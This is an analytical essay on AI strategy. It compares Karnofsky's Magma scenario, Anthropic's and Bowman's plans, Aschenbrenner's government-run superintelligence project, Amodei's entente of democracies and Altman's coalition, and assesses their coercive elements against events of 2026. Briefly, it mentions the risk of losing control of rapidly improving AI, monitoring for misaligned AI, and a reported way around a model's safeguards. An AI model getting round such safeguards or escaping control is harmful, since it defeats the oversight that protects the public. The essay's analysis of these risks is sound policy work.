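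Karnofsky's imagined company, Magma, expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. In the shorter essay, he describes such AI as able to automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Magma works with an imagined International AI Agency, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty. Karnofsky assumes that both mean well and trust each other, which he admits is rosy. The lead is also generous, since no leading American developer was as much as six months ahead of the next on public benchmarks in late 2026.

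Until Magma has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned, its main job is alignment. It should also secure its model weights against theft and publish both evidence about the risks and methods for reducing them. It could relieve the pressure to race by making deals with competitors to share safety information, hold stakes in each other or even merge. Karnofsky thinks such deals may become easier once Magma is clearly in front, because companies currently disagree about which of them will matter in the end. The agency monitors every major project. Its endorsement might help careful developers recruit staff or obtain compute, and if it has legal powers it can have careless ones penalised or closed.

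Once Magma has aligned AI, it should use it for defence. Its systems could find and patch security holes before hostile AI exploits them, and look for signs of misaligned AI at large. Selling good products widely would also make it harder for unsafe developers, or their AIs, to earn money. Magma should keep improving its systems so that the safest AI remains the most capable. Karnofsky suggests that Magma might sell some products only to states that let the agency inspect, and possibly shut down, AI projects on their territory. This would start as a conditional offer but become coercion if Magma threatened to withdraw products a state already depended on.

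Karnofsky gives three reasons why all this might fail. Alignment methods could stop working as systems grow more capable, a few dangerous AIs could do catastrophic damage even in a world full of safe ones, or the incautious developers could spend more and pull ahead. He reserves "drastic measures" for these cases. The agency might then recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development "by any means necessary, including via credible threat of military intervention, by cyberattack" or, if it had the power, authorise them to do so. Magma could argue for the same thing, though Karnofsky expects it to have less influence than the agency. Its AI could also help governments by designing surveillance systems, weapons and techniques of persuasion.

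In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky describes how governments might come to monitor and stop unsafe AI projects. Companies would first promise not to build systems that fail certain safety tests, new companies would feel pressure to do the same, and regulations and treaties would follow. He notes that the United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programmes, without their permission, and might try to stop one with sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes. It could treat AI projects similarly if they used huge amounts of compute and would not disclose their safety practices. He considers such intervention one of the main hopes if dangerous AI seems about to be deployed, even though governments might have to act on limited information.

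Karnofsky openly accepts coercion by states as a last resort. The rival could be a company or a government, domestic or foreign. But he does not discuss a rival with nuclear weapons, which could respond to a threat of military intervention with a nuclear threat. He recognizes that approaching governments might backfire if they decided to deploy the most advanced AI they could before their rivals did, and he wanted anyone who approached them to know them well already. In 2022 he thought it was too early to push for a regulator or for drastic government action.

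Two of Karnofsky's suggestions would give the company itself a more dangerous role. First, Magma and the agency might have to advocate deploying an AI that could cause a catastrophe, if others were about to deploy something worse. He calls this a "true last resort" and warns that anyone in that position will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. Second, if several powers were making credible attempts at lasting domination after alignment had become a less pressing problem, companies like Magma might help "some particular beneficial coalition gain (or solidify) its dominance of global affairs". He does not say who would decide which coalition was beneficial.

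Karnofsky has written that people often discuss this problem in terms of pivotal acts, a framing he doesn't prefer. In his version, many actors share the work and the use of force is left to governments, as Critch wanted. But Magma would help build the tools of suppression. If its competitors learned that it was preparing to, they would have much the same reasons to be afraid and to rush that Critch described.

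### Anthropic's "Core Views" and Bowman's checklist

Anthropic set out its position as a company in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, and described what it would do if the problem turned out to be easy, difficult or practically impossible. In the worst case, there is no way to make AI safe once it is more capable than people, and nobody should build such AI. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If alignment were possible but very slow, the world might need to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it. Anthropic said it should assume that it could be in one of these bad cases until it had good evidence otherwise.

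Under this plan, Anthropic provides the evidence and relies on others to stop developers. Stopping a determined developer would require at least legal compulsion, but Anthropic does not say which institutions would apply it, or what Anthropic would do if they ignored its warning. In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the post, Matuschak complained that it contained nothing on how the company's actions would affect other laboratories or how the company would deal with governments.

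Anthropic's warning might also be hard to believe. Anthropic could show that every known method had failed, but a competitor could answer that its researchers had missed the right one. The warning would be most convincing if Anthropic stopped building such systems itself, even though this would badly hurt its business. But without support from governments, only the developers who had not believed the warning would then keep building them.

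Sam Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote *The Checklist* (2024), a list of what a developer in Anthropic's position would have to get right. He called it "my own opinionated take". He argued that Anthropic should keep up with the frontier, because otherwise it would lose most of its chance to contribute. He wanted it to make its first very powerful systems safe enough to use, and then have them do much of the remaining safety research. He also wanted Anthropic to be ready to pause under the safety policy it had at the time, even if it didn't know for how long and the cost might threaten the business. Such a pause would restrain only Anthropic and would do nothing to stop a rival.

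Bowman gave no checklist for the period when AI is broadly superhuman, because he hoped the company would have no major decisions left to make by then. He expected governments to be heavily involved. If the company still had such decisions to make, he thought its main aim should be to pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, including institutions that do not exist yet.

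Bowman's account is clearer than most about who should authorise the use of a decisive lead, and it rules out the company carrying out a pivotal act on its own authority. But the handover to outside institutions could come very late. Critch wanted laboratories to bring in outsiders before they had AGI, while those outsiders could still influence what was built. Under Bowman's approach, the company might not approach them until it had the most powerful technology in the world, and institutions created in a hurry would depend on the company to understand what it had made. The company would also judge which institutions were legitimate and wise enough.

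Handing over the decision doesn't make a rival wait either. One reader, replying to *The Checklist*, wanted more than three years between the first AIs that could replace human researchers and the point when a developer would have to build substantially superhuman ones to stay competitive. The reader would put much more effort than Bowman into gaining that time, using huge amounts of AI labour. A company with a lead of a few months would need its rivals to slow down too, by agreement or under pressure.

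### Racing to stay in front

Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* reuses Karnofsky's Magma. Redwood is an AI safety research nonprofit, not a frontier developer. In this version, Magma should scale up its AI aggressively until AI speeds up software research by a factor of more than about three. Until then, it should spend most of its safety budget preparing for what follows. Magma can also make safety measures easier for other developers to adopt, give them more reason to do so, and make the world more resilient to the AI of those who don't. None of these steps forces anyone to stop. The risk is that rivals see only Magma's aggressive scaling and scale aggressively too.

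Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He spoke as an employee, but the interview is not a company statement. According to a summary by his interviewer, Wiblin, Karnofsky thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but still gave roughly even odds of a good outcome. He also rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer wants to slow down and races only because the others do.

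*Racing through a minefield* describes two companies that would both "love to move slowly and be careful" but race because each fears the other. A deal or a merger could let both slow down. If real developers are mostly racing because they want to, such a deal offers them little. A careful leader would then have to convince them of the danger, make their AI less harmful to everyone else, or ask a government to stop them.

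## Aschenbrenner's government-led AGI project

In the scenario Karnofsky imagined, a company builds the AI but leaves the use of force to governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over building the AI as well. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner was an original member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and has said that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on the coming of superintelligence. He is now an investor.

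The essays were widely read. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national AI programme, notes that people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. In 2024, after the essays came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project for AGI.

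### From automated research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. He imagines a hundred million such systems making "a decade's leaps in a year" and soon producing superintelligence, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. Superintelligent systems could then design weapons, and he expects a century of military progress in less than ten years.

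In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

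Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. This is the most speculative step in his argument. A nuclear state needs only a few surviving warheads to destroy several cities, and an attacker could not know beforehand that it had found them all. A research lead also produces only designs at first, whereas the 1991 coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained with. He expects robots to speed up manufacturing too, but that would be a second major advance, and it would have to come while the lead lasted.

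Aschenbrenner did not think the United States would keep its lead by default. Over the previous decade, he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms or the weights of a finished model. His most urgent demand was therefore to lock down the laboratories, which would deny China both without requiring its cooperation.

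### Why two years might be enough and two months would not

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to have a "healthy lead" of, say, two years. He expects that during the intelligence explosion, developers will sometimes be unsure whether they can still control their systems. They might then need to pause development for six months, or move much of their compute from building stronger AI to alignment research. A leader can do this safely only if its rival will not overtake it in the meantime. He wrote that with a two-month lead, "we have no margin at all for safety".

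If a decade of progress takes one year, a two-month lead equals about 20 months of progress at the old pace. That may be enough to win a war, but the lead would not last through a six-month delay. The table compares three leads, assuming China continues at full speed while the United States waits.

| American lead | Equivalent at the old pace | Position after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | China ahead by 4 months |
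| 6.5 months | About 5 years | United States ahead by two weeks |
| 24 months | 20 years | United States ahead by 18 months |

The middle row uses 80,000 Hours' estimate of the current gap with China, and the delay would erase nearly all of it. In the last row, the initial lead is at the lower end of the technological gap that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War, and most of it remains after the delay.

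If AI also did safety research ten times as fast, a two-month lead would allow 20 months' worth. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the results, and they would not think any faster. Two months would not cover even the delay Aschenbrenner imagines in the chapter *IV. The Project*, where officials with ambiguous test results must decide whether to postpone a training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen their model.

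Actual progress is far slower than the tenfold speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was a speed-up of 1.9, and at that rate a two-month lead equals less than four months of progress at the old pace. But the case for a healthy lead does not depend on the tenfold figure, because a six-month delay uses up six months of lead at any speed.

### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a safety treaty while the race is still close. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also realise that a few months' head start could be decisive, and would be tempted to cheat. A ban on superintelligence would lack the safety margin of 1980s nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained a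 cheater little.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States "offer a deal to China and other adversaries" once it is clear that the United States is going to win. It would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In *The Project* he adds that the United States should promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on AI with military uses. He compares this deal to Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

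The shared benefits are a conditional offer, but the promise of noninterference can amount to a threat. Countries are entitled not to be attacked, so if China must give up its AI project to avoid attack, it faces a threat on both Nozick's and Wertheimer's tests. Aschenbrenner never writes that the United States would attack a country that refused. But he says that adversaries will know "their only option is to come to the table", and he wants the United States to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He models his plan on the nuclear regime, which he says was "ultimately underwritten by American military power". The plan is coercive, though its threat is implicit. He does not say whether a refusal would lead to sanctions, sabotage or war, or who in the government would decide.

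The nuclear comparison also makes the plan look better than it is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let China and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons, whereas Aschenbrenner's deal would require China to give up superintelligence while the United States kept it. That is closer to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union refused. American military power also failed to stop North Korea from leaving the treaty and building a bomb.

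Schelling saw that a threat needs a credible promise to go with it, and China would have good reason to doubt America's promise. After giving up its own project, China would depend on the goodwill of a country that was growing stronger every month, under later presidents who had not made the promise. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the United States could bind itself to keep it. If it could not, China might prefer to risk a last attempt at sabotage, one of the outcomes he hopes the deal would prevent.

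### What happens to the American laboratories

Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 "the leading labs will ('voluntarily') merge" in a US government project, and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

Aschenbrenner says that the state need not literally own the laboratories, so Dubach goes a little too far in calling the project the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner suggests that the laboratories might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud computing companies. Once the dangerous period had passed, they could sell civilian products again, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers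 to build the 707 airliner. But the companies would lose control of their most important work. Aschenbrenner doesn't say what would happen to one that refused, though his quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest that he expects pressure, which would amount to legal compulsion if it included legal penalties.

OpenAI's promise to step aside is weak today because American competitors could catch up. A merger would remove that problem, and the United States could then use its whole lead over China for safety. Aschenbrenner also thinks that only the state can protect the work from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. With superintelligence, he writes, the head of a private laboratory might overthrow the government.

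Aschenbrenner would bring Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies into the project, on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret pact, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would act as a check on the United States, and a similar veto would let them do so. But in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research, so an ally relying on such a pact would want firmer guarantees.

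### Timelines and money

In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027. Kannegieter argued that language models matched patterns in their training data and could not reason about new situations, that good data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He cited as evidence ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

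Some of this evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original puzzles. This weakens the claim that the models of 2024 were near a limit, but it doesn't prove that AGI will arrive in 2027, since solving puzzles is a small part of what people do at work.

Kannegieter's warning about urgency has held up better. He argued that leaders who believe a struggle for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, citing the red scares and American support for coups in Latin America as results of such fear. If AGI is a decade further off, there is time for safety research and for governments to build trust. A later date would weaken the case for starting a crash programme now, but it would not answer the argument for a healthy lead, which concerns what happens after AI takes over the research.

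Kannegieter also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Someone who owns shares in chip or power companies profits when others believe that the government will spend trillions on chips and power. But a person who sincerely expected that spending would invest too, so the fund is weak evidence about whether he is right. It is still a good reason to check his claims, especially the dates, since investors need to know when something will happen as well as whether it will.

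### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, argue from the plan's own assumptions that racing to build superintelligence would be disastrous. They accept that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

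If superintelligence can neutralise nuclear weapons, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that either country would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

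The last of these objections is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a two-year lead because it leaves time for safety, but a longer lead makes it more obvious to China that it will lose and gives it more to gain from attacking. A shorter lead makes war less likely but an accident more likely. Better security doesn't solve this, because if China can't keep up by stealing American research, its remaining option is force. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the deal he proposes gives China something to lose by attacking, but that depends on how far China trusts American promises.

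Katzke and Futerman also argue that a military advantage large enough to defeat every other state would require AI to improve extremely quickly, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. This objection is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who shares the worry and wants a long lead because of it.

Their remaining objection is that whoever controlled superintelligence would hold as much power over other Americans as over China. Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders, since these have kept the army from seizing power for more than two centuries. He also suggests having the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But he writes elsewhere that a dictator's robot soldiers would never disobey, and that a company's chief executive could stage a coup without his staff because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of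 a president. An illegal order is harder to stop when no human has to carry it out, and a hurried, secret project leaves Congress little chance to add other safeguards.

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify that neither is doing so. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing to build superintelligence whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

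With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But the result depends heavily on the reward for winning alone. If that reward is 9 points instead of 2, a country needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. If it is more than 10, racing is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory with a healthy lead is probably the safest path, so he would presumably put the reward very high. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect a winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy.

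They are confident about verification because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That is doubtful, because in late 2026 the most capable models came from companies that also sold them to the public, and the chips that serve customers can also run automated AI researchers. Inspectors could probably count chips and measure electricity use, but finding out what the chips were doing would be much harder. Aschenbrenner's fear of cheating is therefore reasonable, but he dismisses the alternative too quickly. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that he doesn't properly consider a pause, is too pessimistic about cooperation, and is too optimistic that AGI will not lead to nuclear war.

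### The forecast against the events of 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the government project to be under way by 2028. By early December 2026, the government had intervened in the industry several times but had not taken over AI development.

The first clash was over what the government could do with AI. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. In April an appeals court declined to suspend the designation, though another judge had blocked a wider ban on government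 use of Claude.

Penalising a company over its terms is coercion, but it hindered the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted by pushing a leading laboratory away from the military. It also shows how a merger might limit dissent. The company that objected to mass surveillance was private and could refuse, but the same people would have been much less free to refuse inside a government project.

In a stronger sign of state control, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that the government gave no details of its national security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards,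 and said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, already known flaws.

The government's single letter had taken two frontier models off the market the same day, under existing export controls. This makes Aschenbrenner's prediction that the state would not leave such systems to a start-up seem more plausible. But the order restricted access to models that Anthropic had already built, and left Anthropic in charge of building the next ones. The setback was also brief, since by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

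Public ownership also came up that month. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that the president named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as possible targets. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits, but not necessarily any say over research. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) went much further, but its aim was to keep AI out of the hands of oligarchs, while Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to beat China.

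The White House accord of 29 September fits his prediction of "voluntary" cooperation better. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a pledge to accept outside reviews and carry out risk assessments and internal checks. The pledge appears to have no legal force, and it doesn't commit the companies to pooling their researchers or compute.

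Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force is a committee that coordinates policy and has no stated power to enforce the accord, though its name and the choice of an intelligence chief could have come from Aschenbrenner's essays. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its recommendations should come in early 2027. Clayton's statement that "the risk of not being first is high" is close to Aschenbrenner's view. If the Force recommends a shared research site or trillions for chips, Aschenbrenner's forecast will look much stronger.

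The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions, including those over misuse of American AI by foreign states. The task force would also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It may help protect the laboratories from theft, but it does not put the government in charge of them.

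None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he gave the project until 2028 and expected Washington to act late and clumsily, as it did with Covid. He also thought the state would have to draw in companies that had hardly considered government control, but by the end of November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, found no new laws and no real enforcement. Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI. A government that wants American companies to go faster has little reason to take them over while they are ahead, and might do so only if China caught up or a disaster occurred at home.

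## Amodei's 2024 proposal for an entente of democracies

In October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan with much the same aim. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and, if possible, stay ahead. He expected private AI companies to work closely with governments but did not suggest merging them into a state project.

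The plan takes up only a few paragraphs of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and writes that it could arrive as early as 2026.

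Amodei expects powerful AI to improve health almost everywhere, but he sees no strong reason for it to favour democracy or peace. If anything, he fears the opposite, because AI will probably make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can "set the terms" on which it enters the world. This would keep autocracies from overpowering democracies and help prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies.

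### From chips to a bargain

Amodei's "current guess" at the best approach is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick, while offering the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As the coalition gained support, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting its terms.

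| Step | Means | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the supply chain | None against a rival, though it makes denial easier | No |
| Scale quickly | None against a rival | No |
| Block or delay access to chips and equipment | Denial of inputs | Only if supply depends on what the adversary does |
| Achieve military superiority | Armed force, held in reserve | If the coalition uses it to back a demand |
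| Share benefits with supporters | Conditional offer | Not while refusal costs only the benefits |
| Isolate the worst adversaries | Not specified | If the isolation ends only when they accept |
| Offer adversaries the same bargain | Conditional offer backed by the stick | Yes, on the most natural reading |

The final bargain in Amodei's proposal is a threat because, as in Aschenbrenner's deal, peace is part of what adversaries get for complying. They "give up competing with democracies", and in return they receive the benefits and do "not fight a superior foe". The coalition's military strength would not be a threat by itself, since the coalition might want it only to deter and repel attacks, and would then leave peaceful states alone.

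Amodei may have meant "fight" more loosely, as a long rivalry that the adversary cannot win. A state that refused would then only miss out on the benefits and continue to fall behind. Even so, the coalition would have put it in that position by cutting off its chips and isolating it. This is the same problem as with the embargo, where the seller imposes the punishment early and then presents ending it as an offer.

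He also doesn't say what "competing" covers. It could mean building powerful AI, arming against the coalition, or perhaps selling rival products. Aschenbrenner was more specific about what China would have to give up. A vague demand makes coercion less likely to work, because the adversary can't tell what would satisfy the coalition and may suspect that nothing would.

An autocrat would have another reason to refuse. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their AI to win the "information war" by giving people in autocracies news and AI services that their governments cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Aschenbrenner's deal included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but Amodei's does not. Rulers who accepted his bargain might get new medicines along with a tool that helps their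 subjects overthrow them, which makes the carrot less attractive and the plan more reliant on the stick.

Amodei does not say how large a lead the coalition needs before it makes demands, which body would authorise them, or whether it would ever attack a state that refused. He writes only that the plan would require "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

### What Atoms for Peace offered and demanded

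Amodei calls the sharing of benefits "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the main nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and find ways to use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. In 1954 Congress changed the law to let the United States share civilian nuclear technology, and over the following years the United States helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors and fuel. In return, those countries promised not to use this help for weapons and accepted inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later took over much of the inspecting.

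Atoms for Peace was a conditional offer to the countries that received reactors, because a country that declined lost only American help. Its conditions were narrower than Amodei's, since recipients had to keep the technology peaceful but did not have to help promote democracy. Franco's Spain, the Shah's Iran and apartheid South Africa all took part. Eisenhower also invited the Soviet Union to contribute from the start, whereas Amodei would bring in the entente's adversaries last, once they had given up competing.

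The programme also shows how hard it is to share a technology's benefits without its dangers. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water. An AI supplier could keep tighter control by leaving the model on its own servers and letting other countries use it remotely. It could refuse military requests or cut off a user who broke the rules. But hospitals and businesses would come to rely on the model, so the supplier could later pressure those countries by threatening to withdraw access, as with the products of Karnofsky's Magma.

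### An "eternal 1991"

Amodei hopes the strategy will lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies gain the upper hand and keep it. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two years after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Amodei knows that things turned out differently, and points out that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to liberalise China.

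The United States did not have a decisive lead in 1991, however. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and the Communist Party stayed in power in China. Adversaries might tolerate a return to that situation, but they would have far more reason to prevent a coalition from becoming strong enough to make them give up competing, because it would have far more power than the United States had then.

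In a footnote, Amodei credits the idea to RAND, a research institute that has advised the American military since the 1940s. He says the name comes from the title of a forthcoming RAND paper "that lays out roughly the strategy I describe". He does not name the authors or report their reasoning. The footnote shows that security analysts as well as AI executives were discussing the idea, but it adds no evidence that the strategy would work.

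Not all RAND researchers favour trying to win, either. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They would make AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that this strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

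### One power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less to train. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that American export controls mattered more than ever, even though DeepSeek's success under them might make them seem pointless.

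Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China obtained that many chips, the world would be bipolar, with such AI on both sides. He did not think even an equal balance would be safe, because China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be unipolar. He said this might not last, but he argued that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

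Three months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had predicted that AI would probably speed up AI development, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine". He thought that slow experiments, scarce data and the limits of the physical world would hold back even a very intelligent system. If he was right, a temporary lead is less likely to become a lasting one. Even a strong feedback effect would not by itself lengthen the lead in calendar time. To make its lead last, the coalition would probably have to use it against the rival, either by continuing to deny the rival chips or by exploiting its own military superiority before the rival caught up.

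Amodei responded to the news about cheap training by saying that costs had been falling all along. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given level of capability by a factor of about four each year. He argued that companies spend the savings on more capable models, so whoever has the most chips still has the lead.

The same guess gives a rough idea of how long an advantage in chips lasts. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. Two years of fourfold savings would cut the computing power needed to train a given model by a factor of 16, so China could then train a model that only the United States can train today. This calculation assumes that all American chips serve one training run, but several companies share them and use many to serve customers. China can also catch up sooner by copying, and the measured gap is only about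 six and a half months. Denying chips can therefore delay China, but it cannot by itself make the American lead permanent.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, which Amodei valued at roughly $1 billion. He thought some were bought legally before the rules tightened, others were of a type still allowed, and some were very likely smuggled. He argued that buyers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred times as much. He wanted the government to close the remaining loopholes before China could accumulate millions of chips, and Anthropic made the same case in 2026.

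The chip controls Amodei defended work like brute force rather than coercion, because he names nothing that China could do to get the chips. In a footnote, he says that the aim is to prevent military dominance and that everyone should be able to benefit from AI in science and medicine. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk discussed the tension between these aims with him in an interview after R1's release. The same model may be able to design both drugs and weapons, and the footnote does not explain how China would get the first use without the second. The most obvious answer is access through servers that the coalition controls, which would leave China dependent on the coalition.

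Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. He says that they are not a way to "duck the competition" and that he does not regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects to the choice he presents. It concedes that an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only options, even if AI becomes as powerful as the executives predict.

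### Altman's coalition

Sam Altman had already presented a similar choice in the Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits around the world, or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench and expand their power, and that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat*). He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could force companies to hand over user data and build new cyberweapons.

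Altman wanted a coalition led by the United States. It would improve security to protect its lead, build many more data centres and power plants, agree on export controls and foreign investment rules, and create new institutions to set norms for AI. He mentioned the body that coordinates internet domain names as one possible model for these institutions. He told Axios (2024) that the federal and state governments were not taking the matter seriously enough.

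Amodei and Altman would both deny inputs to rivals and share benefits with friends, but Altman did not call for military superiority or describe a point at which adversaries would have to give in. He suggested a fund that countries could draw on if they committed to democratic rules for AI. He also wanted to keep talking to China. His article contains no clear threat, though he left open what would happen to a country that stayed outside the coalition and kept building AI.

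Altman had moved far from the OpenAI Charter's promise to step aside for a careful rival. He now wrote that countries and technologists with a lead had a responsibility to use it to build a more democratic world. He also asked for data centres and power plants, which OpenAI itself needed.

### Tegmark's objection

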